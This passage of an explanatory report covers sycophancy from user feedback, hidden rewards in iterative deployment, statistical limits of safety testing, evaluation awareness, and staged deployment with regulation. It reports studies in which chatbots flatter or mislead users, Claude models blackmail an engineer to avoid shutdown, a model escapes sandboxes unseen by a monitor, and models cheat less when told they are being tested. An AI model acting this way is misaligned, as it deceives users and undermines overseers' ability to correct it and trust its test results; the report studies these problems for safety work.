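
The goodbyes appeared because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In one case, the version with the highest weight kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The Love reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals because users seldom reward a refusal.

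These harms are much milder than those in the simulations. But Han and colleagues compared averages across users and broad types of use, so they could easily have missed serious harm to a small group.

Later work suggests that approval is only part of the cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the score they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence against blaming all sycophancy on preference data, but it is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because these models learned from prepared datasets and not from users' ratings of a live product.

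Who rates the answers also seems to matter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three large sets of human preferences and found only a weak overall preference for agreement, often strongest where the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on answers. On the same kind of claim, it lost slightly more often than it won in a dataset built to study diverse values, with annotators from five countries. This difference fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

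### A reward that nobody wrote down

A company can get the same effect without training on ratings. People publish the model outputs they like, and the next model learns from web pages that include them. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove that repeating this cycle of release, selection and retraining amounts to reinforcement learning.

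The proof starts from REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, each output gets a reward, and training makes each one more likely in proportion to its reward. Now let the reward be 1 for an output that users keep and 0 for one that they discard. The discarded outputs drop out of the calculation, which leaves ordinary training on the kept ones. If users keep K of N outputs, then

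REINFORCE update = (K/N) × update from ordinary training on the kept outputs.

The fraction K/N changes the size of the training step but not its direction. Users therefore set the reward by choosing which outputs to keep, though neither they nor the developer wrote it down. Outputs kept from earlier models can be treated the same way if they are given an extra weight.

Corrêa and colleagues tested the loop on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with 1,000 tasks from each of three planning puzzles. In Blocksworld the model rearranges stacks of blocks, in Rovers it directs robots on Mars, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes around a grid. A program stood in for the users and discarded every plan that didn't work. The researchers kept the shortest working plan for each task, added it to those from earlier generations and trained the next generation on the collection.

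After five generations, the model solved 196% more tasks in both Blocksworld and Sokoban and 401% more in Rovers. It also found longer plans, including many of up to 35 steps in Blocksworld, where the original model mostly managed up to 20. Selection accounted for most of the gain. Starting from 52 solved Blocksworld tasks, the model reached 154 when trained on 356 selected examples, but only 79 when trained on 4,017 examples without selection.

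The researchers tested each generation on the same tasks it had practised on, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of problem. The program also selected plans that were correct, whereas real users select what they like, so the same mechanism could strengthen flattery as easily as planning. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a hidden reward could work against a model's safety training, but they did not test this.

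An earlier paper, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024), analyzes an image generator that offers several pictures, of which the user picks one for the next training set. It proves that when users choose among many options, each round multiplies how often an output appears by a factor that depends on how much users like it. If users are twice as likely to pick a flattering answer as a candid one, the odds of flattery double every round, and flattering answers grow from 10% to 78% of the total in five rounds. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, t rounds of selection correspond to preference training of strength β = t.

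If a model is repeatedly retrained on just the outputs its users prefer, it loses variety until only the most popular outputs remain. Mixing original data into every round limits how far it can drift. The proof assumes that users' tastes stay fixed, but a chatbot may change them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models this larger loop, in which outputs shape the tastes that determine the next training data.

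### Removing a failure without removing its cause

Developers also use the flywheel to correct mistakes, by retraining a system on its observed failures. Williams and colleagues tried something similar with their booking chatbot, using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings, but training still rewarded it for hiding the error, so it learned to talk users out of travelling instead. This also avoided a bad rating and was harder to detect.

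*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a related problem in safety training. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The company's researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in generated dilemmas similar to the tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

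Training on cases like the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. This can be worse than no fix, because the problem remains but the test no longer reveals it.

The researchers then used conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These were quite unlike the test, where the AI itself faces the dilemma and can act. They still worked as well on the test as the larger set of cases that resembled it, with one twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did best overall in the audit.

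Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures came from a gap in safety training, almost all of which had used ordinary chats where the model had no tools. When given tools and a dramatic story, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned about AIs from general text, including science fiction. They cite as evidence that misbehaviour rose when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

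A comparison of two models Anthropic released supports the same conclusion. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in them. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

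Narrow fixes make sense for narrow problems, such as the delivery robot's trouble with glass doors. Kutasov and colleagues also consider it sensible to train a model directly against a specific trick that gets it to break its rules. They don't claim that their broader training would stop a model from gaming a badly chosen reward, so a signal that rewards flattery still needs to be fixed.

### Which remedies work?

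The Anthropic results support testing on situations that differ in kind from the training cases. General-purpose benchmarks are not enough. When Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into their training data, benchmark scores improved but the therapy chatbot remained harmful, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the mix. They recommend inspecting conversations like those the model trained on, where behaviour aimed at a few users is more likely to show up.

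Another remedy is to keep approval separate from safety. Han and colleagues trained separate reward models for Love, helpfulness and safety. This limited the damage, but they added the scores together, so a gain in Love could still offset a loss in helpfulness or safety. The safety score fell in both Love-trained versions. They suggest counting Love only when an answer is already helpful, but have not tested this. OpenAI's equivalent for release decisions is a new rule that good A/B results cannot outweigh a behaviour problem.

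Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from answers that agree with a false claim to cancel their advantage. In the example with equal bonuses, the penalty would be 0.5. They prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while keeping sycophancy from rising above its original level, but they have not tried it in full training. The method requires software that can reliably recognise agreement, including agreement by hint or omission.

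Replacing human raters with an AI judge may bring the problem back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges told to emphasise values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with judges told to play those values down. Personalisation, which OpenAI also promised after the GPT-4o episode, carries a similar risk. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

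Developers can also wait to ask for feedback until users have seen the results of the advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from a simulated customer. It scored the real value to the customer as −1 for a purchase that failed their requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on its price. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while real value fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models had 8K screens when neither did.

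The researchers then showed the customer a simulated outcome, such as a television without 8K, before asking for the rating. Value and satisfaction rose together, and both also improved in a study with human participants. The method can work even with an imperfect simulator, as long as the simulator never receives the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot cannot influence the predicted outcome.

Real outcomes take longer to observe and are harder to attribute to one answer. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict from individual responses. Return visits are also a doubtful measure of benefit, because users who have become dependent on a chatbot also keep using it.

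Even a late rating can mislead if the user never discovers the mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were more favourable than average for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were well below average when the distortion had actually affected users' value judgements or actions, but stayed above average when users had come to hold distorted beliefs. A developer would therefore need to check the facts independently.

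## How much safety can be shown before release?

Far fewer people would experience a system's mistakes if its developer could measure its safety before release. Testing works well for common failures, but rare and serious ones soon require more tests than most developers can run.

### How long does a clean test have to be?

Suppose a system fails in a share F of trials, so it gets through any one trial with probability R = 1 − F. Its chance of getting through n trials in a row is Rⁿ. If that chance is only 5% and the system gets through anyway, the tester has good reason to think that the true failure rate is below F. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. For any confidence level C, the tester needs Rⁿ = 1 − C, which gives

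n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

At 95% confidence the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3. When failures are rare, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, so n is about 3/F. Equivalently, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. If a robot completes 1,000 deliveries without a failure, we can conclude only that it probably fails less than 3 times in 1,000.

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the formula to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a driverless car's rate is no higher, its developer needs 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year, so the test would take 12.5 years.

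A car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it has a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, the developer would need about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim.

A test with no deaths also gives only an upper limit on the death rate, and estimating the rate itself takes much longer. If a tester counts x deaths, chance alone moves the count by about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x of the total. Bringing this down to 20% takes 96 deaths, so no developer could run such a test before release. At the death rate of human drivers, it would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

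Kalra and Paddock give the miles needed for deaths and for less serious events, with the time their fleet would take:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, if no failures occur | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
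| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Safer systems are harder to assess because they produce fewer failures to count. A car ten times as safe has to drive ten times as far before anyone can estimate its death rate equally well. A large advantage over human drivers is easier to demonstrate than a small one, but updates usually bring small improvements. Showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

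As a data flywheel makes a system safer, the same problem makes each further improvement harder to confirm. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, confirming that an update has halved a delivery robot's failure rate takes roughly 12,000 deliveries if the old rate was 1 in 1,000, and roughly 120,000 if it was 1 in 10,000.

### Three million tasks for an AI agent

Suppose a developer wants to show that an AI agent makes a serious mistake, such as deleting a customer's records, in no more than one task in a million. By the 3/n rule, this takes about three million clean tasks. If each task lasts an hour, 1,000 copies of the agent could finish them in about four months. That is expensive but possible, which makes software agents look much easier to test than cars. (One in a million is also not very strict. A service that handles ten million tasks a day could still have ten serious failures a day.)

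However, the rule works only if the tasks are clean, independent and representative, and developers struggle to meet any of these conditions.

A record without failures is evidence of safety only to the extent that failures would have been noticed. If the developer's checks catch half of all serious failures, the same claim requires six million tasks without an alarm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The search found three cases but missed a set of records that contained a fourth.

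Automated monitors can miss failures too. In tests reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments meant to isolate them. Of the escape attempts that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 made in the weakest sandbox, 45% succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. The model had its safeguards turned off and was following instructions, so these results don't measure how often a model would try to escape in ordinary use.

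Once the developer fixes a failure, the count largely starts again for the new version.

Trials are not independent because failures tend to share causes. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the same kind of configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet each time. Test collections also contain many near-duplicates. Suppose three million tasks consist of 1,000 situations with 3,000 small variations of each. If an agent either always or never fails in a given situation, the developer has effectively run only 1,000 trials. The upper bound is then 3 in 1,000, which is 3,000 times weaker than the developer wanted.

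Representative tasks have the same mix of situations as real use. In Anthropic's figures, the incident rate depends heavily on that mix. The original 141,000 records, which Anthropic had picked because Claude might have reached the internet, contained three incidents, or about one in 47,000. After the fourth incident, the company widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as severe, which makes the rate about one in 120 million. Customers should expect neither rate, since they bring different tasks and the released models have safeguards that these tests left out.

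Each new stage of a deployment changes the mix of users and tasks again. Some new users will also deliberately search for requests that make the agent fail, and a random sample of past tasks is little help in predicting whether they will succeed. The timing of tests also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers who see only the final version shortly before release cannot catch incidents that arise earlier in development.

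### Can developers get by with fewer tests?

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need evidence besides miles driven. Each of the main alternatives replaces some of the testing with an assumption.

One option is to count less serious failures, which happen more often. Soon after the RAND report, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a message to a system safety mailing list, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. By Bishop's reading of RAND's graph, this would take about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each in a year. He pointed out that seat belts and air bags, which driverless cars will still have, stop most crashes from killing anyone.

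Bishop's proposal assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. If the car crashes half as often but each crash is three times as likely to kill, it looks twice as safe by his measure but causes 50% more deaths. Crashes are still a reasonable indicator of safety, since a developer can examine how severe each one was. Takeovers by a safety driver are a worse indicator. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) calls it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat falling takeovers as proof of safety. As the software improves, drivers may come to trust it too much and fail to step in when they should. A company that knows it will be judged on takeovers also has a reason to discourage them.

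Scenario tests require fewer miles than ordinary driving because they stage dangerous situations directly. Suppose a child runs in front of a car once in every 100,000 miles, and a developer stages this on a track with a dummy. After 3,000 clean trials, the 3/n rule puts the chance of hitting the child below 1 in 1,000, so this situation adds at most one collision per 100 million miles. Ordinary driving would take 300 million miles to supply the same 3,000 encounters. The calculation depends on a realistic dummy and a good estimate of how often children run into the road. It also covers only this one situation, so the developer needs a list of all the others that matter. Such a list can miss something important, as when the delivery robot's engineers did not think of kerbs.

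Developers can simulate far more miles than they can drive. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million. The simulated total is more than the 8.8 billion miles in RAND's calculation, but it is evidence of safety only to the extent that people can trust the simulator. If half of all fatal crashes come from situations that the simulator leaves out, billions of simulated miles without a fatal crash are no evidence about that half. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that developers may be able to test a complete system thoroughly where they can automate the tests or have high confidence in the simulation. Thorough testing is hard for cars because they constantly interact with many kinds of surroundings.

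### Starting from what is already known

RAND's calculation assumes that nothing is known about a car's safety before it is driven. In practice, the developer has already studied the design and tested the parts, and Bayesian methods combine this earlier evidence with the results of driving.

Zhao and colleagues' 2019 paper imagines a company that aims to make its car 100 times as safe as a human driver. Before road testing, an assessor has some level of confidence that the company has succeeded. Assessors can rarely justify more detailed beliefs than this, so the method fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible. It assumes that if the car has missed its goal, its death rate is only just above the human rate, which is the bad case that driving is least likely to expose. After n miles without a death,

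odds that the car is safe enough = starting odds × e^(n(p − ε)),

where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the company's goal. Being 95% confident means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts out 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double them. This takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts out 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9 and has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. One who starts out 95% confident doesn't need any driving at all.

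The method is therefore only as good as the reasons for the starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety equipment, such as a separate system that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify it more thoroughly than a learned driving program. The longer 2020 paper adds another reason for confidence, the record of similar systems. If engineers verified ten earlier designs in the same way and nine proved sound in long use, that is some evidence about the eleventh. Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to new versions and environments. An assessor can carry over part of the old evidence if they can justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates relate.

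AI companies reason in a similar way, though usually without the formula. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that the company's current ones are unlikely to have severe hidden tendencies to misbehave. It lists as a limitation the argument's main weakness, which is that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. An agent's closest equivalent to a car's emergency stop is a sandbox or a strict limit on its permissions. These can justify a good deal of confidence, but somebody has to check that they work, as Anthropic's misconfigured tests showed.

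Kalra and Paddock expect some uncertainty to remain at release even if developers use all of these methods. They suggest pilot studies before widespread use, which is a statistical argument for staged deployment.

### What if the model knows it is in a test?

All of these methods assume that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. Language models can break this assumption because they can often tell the two apart. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, then asked twelve models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family.

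These scores come from asking models directly, so they do not measure how often a model thinks about the question unprompted. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered, without being asked, that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases.

That figure alone does not make the test results worthless. A model can consider a possibility without believing it, and a model that was just as suspicious during real work might behave the same way in both settings. The evidence is mixed on whether the suspicion changes what the model does, which is the important question.

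The clearest sign of a change comes from peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post about a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. If the effect is real, though, even a million more attempts with that line would measure the 7% rate very precisely without showing the developer that the model cheats in 34% of attempts when the line is absent.

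On the other side, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are in a test. But models may notice tests without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models examined, a simple statistical tool could tell test prompts from real ones using only the model's internal activity. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

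Anthropic also looks at internal activity. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it linked awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without this information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of that awareness.

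The error can go in either direction, because a model that believes nothing is real may behave worse. During a cybersecurity test by AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test because the model called the test a simulation. Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were trained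 better or because they recognise the tests.

Researchers have tried two kinds of remedy. One is to change the model's internal activity so that it no longer treats a test as a test. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then changed its internal activity to make it act during a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

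The other remedy is to make tests from real use. OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the new model write a replacement. This gives a much more natural test than an invented dilemma, but Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how much the conversation looked like a test, even when they replaced its last nine messages. The method also needs real conversations, so it works best for a developer that already has a similar system in use.

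## What should a system have to show before its use is widened, and who decides?

Tests before release leave some uncertainty, so each wider stage of deployment exposes people to failures that nobody has seen yet. The developer can use the results of one stage to estimate how much harm the next might do. Someone also has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and a developer that profits from wider use is poorly placed to decide that alone.

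### How large should the next step be?

Suppose an AI agent completes 1,000 tasks without a serious failure. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000. If the developer then gives it 10,000 tasks, it could fail up to 30 times at that bound. More generally, if a clean stage has n tasks and the next stage is k times larger, the bound on the expected number of failures is

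kn × 3/n = 3k.

The bound on total failures in the next stage depends only on how many times larger that stage is than the clean one. A developer who moves from one million clean tasks to ten million faces the same bound of 30 failures, although the longer test does show that each task is safer.

Thirty is a pessimistic figure. If the developer had considered every failure rate equally likely at the start, the best estimate after 1,000 tasks without a failure would be about 10 failures in the next 10,000, with a 9% chance of none. Most developers have better reasons for confidence, but a clean record alone is little reason to expect no failures in a stage ten times as large.

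A developer can set the size of the next stage, as a multiple of the last, by dividing the number of failures it could tolerate by three. If it could tolerate six, the next stage can be twice as large as the last. If even one failure would be too many, the next stage has to be less than a third as large, so the deployment's record alone can't justify expanding it. The developer then needs other evidence, such as staged tests of dangerous situations or a separate emergency stop that engineers have verified.

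A developer can pool the results of stages that had no failures if the system and its setting stay the same. Each new stage can then be as large as all the earlier ones combined, while the bound stays at three failures per stage. Ten such doublings take the total from 1,000 tasks to about a million. Three tenfold increases would reach a million sooner, but the bound would rise to 27 failures per stage.

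These figures assume that the new tasks resemble the old ones, but widening a deployment usually changes the tasks. When the hypothetical delivery robot moved from its office building to the campus, its intervention rate rose sixfold. If failures rise by the same factor, the bound becomes 18k instead of 3k. So it is safer to change one thing at a time, either by adding robots where they already work or by sending a few to a new place.

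### When should a stage stop?

A bound of 30 failures assumes that the developer finishes the stage even after failures occur. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, the first failure occurs after about 333 tasks on average, which gives the developer a chance to stop. The damage then depends on how many tasks the agent completes before the developer notices and acts. If the agent completes 500 tasks a day and the developer needs two days to respond, about three more failures occur in the meantime. If the agent completes all 10,000 tasks on the first day, all 30 failures occur before anyone can intervene.

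The speed of a rollout therefore matters as well as its size. The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update became clear within days, but other failures take much longer to appear. Bad tax advice, for example, may look fine until the tax office writes back months later. In such cases the developer should hold the deployment at its current size until those failures have had time to appear.

Developers should also decide in advance what will make them stop. Stopping at the first failure is often too strict. If the target is one failure in 10,000 tasks, a system that exactly meets it still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a stage of 10,000 tasks. Pausing at the fourth failure instead would stop this system only about 2% of the time. A system that fails 3 times in 1,000 tasks would reach its fourth failure after about 1,300 tasks on average, so the pause would usually prevent most of the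 30 failures expected over the full stage. A single failure should be enough to stop if it is severe or its cause is likely to affect many other tasks.

Without a fixed rule, a developer can keep running the system until its record looks good. Suppose a company restarts its count after each failure and widens the deployment once it has 1,000 clean tasks in a row. A system that fails on 3 in 1,000 tasks will take about 6,400 tasks on average to get such a run and will fail about 19 times along the way. The company may have a plausible excuse for each failure. Restarting the count is reasonable only if engineers have fixed the cause and checked that the fix broke nothing else.

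### Experimenting within a loss budget

When losses are small and reversible, a program can decide how much to experiment. Computer scientists study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses between actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. It has to try unfamiliar actions to find the best one, and some of them will be worse than what it already does. Standard methods eventually learn to choose well, but they guarantee little about performance while they are learning. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) calls this lack of guarantees a major obstacle to using them in practice.

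Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its web page but can't afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue at any time. Their algorithm must satisfy a constraint after every round t:

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

Here μ₀ is the average reward per round from the existing page, the safe baseline, and α is the share of that reward the company is willing to lose.

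Suppose the existing page earns $100 a day and α is 0.1, so the company must average at least $90 a day. Each day with the existing page then adds $10 to a budget for experiments. A new page might earn nothing, which would use up $90, so the company needs nine days with the existing page before it can risk one day of testing. If results show with high confidence that the new page earns at least $70 a day, another day of testing uses at most $20, which two days with the existing page would cover. Once the company is confident that the new page earns at least $90 a day, it can use that page every day.

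In each round, the algorithm picks the action that looks best on an optimistic estimate. It then uses pessimistic estimates to check whether trying that action could break the constraint, and uses the baseline if it could. Wu and colleagues prove that a simpler method, which uses the baseline until the budget could cover all future experiments, multiplies the reward lost to learning, whereas theirs adds only a limited amount. They also prove that some extra loss is unavoidable.

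This works for revenue but not for rare disasters. Suppose the new page earns $110 a day but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of causing a data leak that costs $10 million. On average the leaks cost $1,000 a day, so the company should never use the page. But there is a 90% chance that 1,000 days of testing would pass without a leak, and the page would then look like an improvement. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover such disasters because it assumes that rewards do not stray too far from their average.

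The constraint also applies to the running total, so good days can offset bad ones, even though a month of prompt deliveries does not make up for an injured pedestrian.

### Safety cases with conditions

When a failure could be serious, the developer needs an argument for why it is unlikely under the conditions of the next stage. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, call a claim "constrained" if it holds only within stated limits. One of their examples is the claim that a system is safe when authorised employees use it on text from internal sources. That claim does not cover use by customers or use on text from the internet.

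A related claim is that the system is safe as long as it recognises when it has left its tested conditions and then stops or hands over to a person. This claim can justify wider use, but the developer then has to show that the detection works.

When a developer widens the conditions of use, parts of the old safety case may still apply. The case for the office robot might rest on tests of its brakes, its intervention record and an attendant who walks behind it. On the campus, the brake tests still count for a lot, but the company needs new ones on wet ground. The intervention record covers only the office. If one attendant now watches ten robots on a screen, the company also needs new evidence that someone can step in quickly. It has to go through the whole case and explain why each part still applies.

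Updates raise the same problem. Lee and colleagues propose a case for updates based on controlled procedures for updating and rolling back, a comparison with the previous version, live safety measurements that stay within limits set in advance, and a record of who approved the change. The comparison must show no statistically significant decline on safety tests, which is a weak standard on its own. If an update doubles a failure rate from 1% to 2%, testing each version on 200 tasks will usually show no significant difference. Elsewhere in the paper they use a better standard, which sets the largest acceptable decline in advance and requires enough data to rule out anything worse.

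Their case study is an AI system that replaces one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. On 200 artificial bids, the AI and a human were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans and a preset limit of 5%. This is some evidence that the new arrangement is as consistent as the old one, but two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. Reviewing real bids would also widen the conditions under which the system is used, so the company would need results from real bids.

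Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that no more than about 10% linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment. They also note that many products run on another company's model, which may change without notice. A safety case can then go out of date even if the product's owner has changed nothing.

### Who grants permission?

California has an unusually clear system of stages for driverless cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy commercially. According to Automotive Fleet, it must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones, and prepare a structured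 safety case. The adopted text bars deployment on public roads until the DMV has approved the application.

The mileage requirement can catch a bad system, but it can't show that a system is as safe as a human driver. Even if a car had no crash in 50,000 miles, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate would be 6,000 per 100 million miles, more than 30 times the rate of 190 that Kalra and Paddock gave for reported crashes by human drivers. The safety case, which the company writes itself, therefore has to supply most of the evidence.

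California also monitors companies after granting them permits. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that since 1 July 2026 police can issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. Companies must also report collisions, vehicles that get stuck and certain system failures. Serious or repeated violations can lead to limits on fleet size or routes, or to suspension or loss of the permit, according to Particle.news' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks*. The smaller penalties are useful because a regulator may hesitate to respond to a problem on a few streets by shutting down a whole service, the step California took with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023.

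In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator joins the process earlier. The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016 and gave participating financial firms temporary relief from some rules, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). The European Union's AI Act requires member states to establish sandboxes for AI and, as adopted in 2024, gave them until August 2026. A company in a sandbox agrees on a testing plan with the authority, which can suspend the tests if it finds a serious risk that can't be reduced. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it avoids fines under the Act, but it remains liable for harm to others. Finishing a sandbox does not by itself entitle the company to sell the product, but the company gets a report it can use as evidence that the product meets the Act's requirements.

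Article 60 of the Act also allows certain high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to be tested in real conditions outside a sandbox. The developer needs approval for a testing plan, and a test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants normally have to give informed consent and can withdraw. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A developer could meet this condition for a rejected job application but not for many physical injuries.

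The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must decide how to approve medical devices that will keep changing. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can ask it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that flags suspicious chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release each version only if it misses no more tumours than the last. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application for updates that follow it. A change outside the plan, such as letting the software make diagnoses without a radiologist, would normally need one.

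A data flywheel combined with staged deployment needs both kinds of permission. California's permits control when a system moves to a wider setting, while the FDA's plans control how it changes within its existing use. The FDA's approach depends on knowing in advance what will change and how to test it, which is realistic for an X-ray tool but much harder for a general-purpose language model whose next version may have abilities nobody planned.

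### How should a limit move as evidence arrives?

A regulator usually knows less about a product than the company that makes it. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024, expanded in November 2025), the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo ask what a regulator should do if it doesn't even know how much the company is learning. In their model, a company gradually increases the development or use of a technology that may turn out to be harmful. The company can't reverse the increase, and it is more willing to take risks than the regulator, for example because other people bear part of the harm.

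Their solution is an "adaptive sandbox", in which the company can expand freely up to a firm limit, with no tax on each extra step. The regulator raises the limit as its own evidence of safety improves and lowers it as that evidence worsens.

The company's freedom below the limit is useful because the company is less cautious than the regulator. If it finds something alarming enough to make it stop, the regulator would have wanted to stop too. A tax or subsidy that changes with each step could distort the company's decision about whether to stop. At the limit, the company has to stop however confident it is, because the regulator can't tell whether that confidence is justified.

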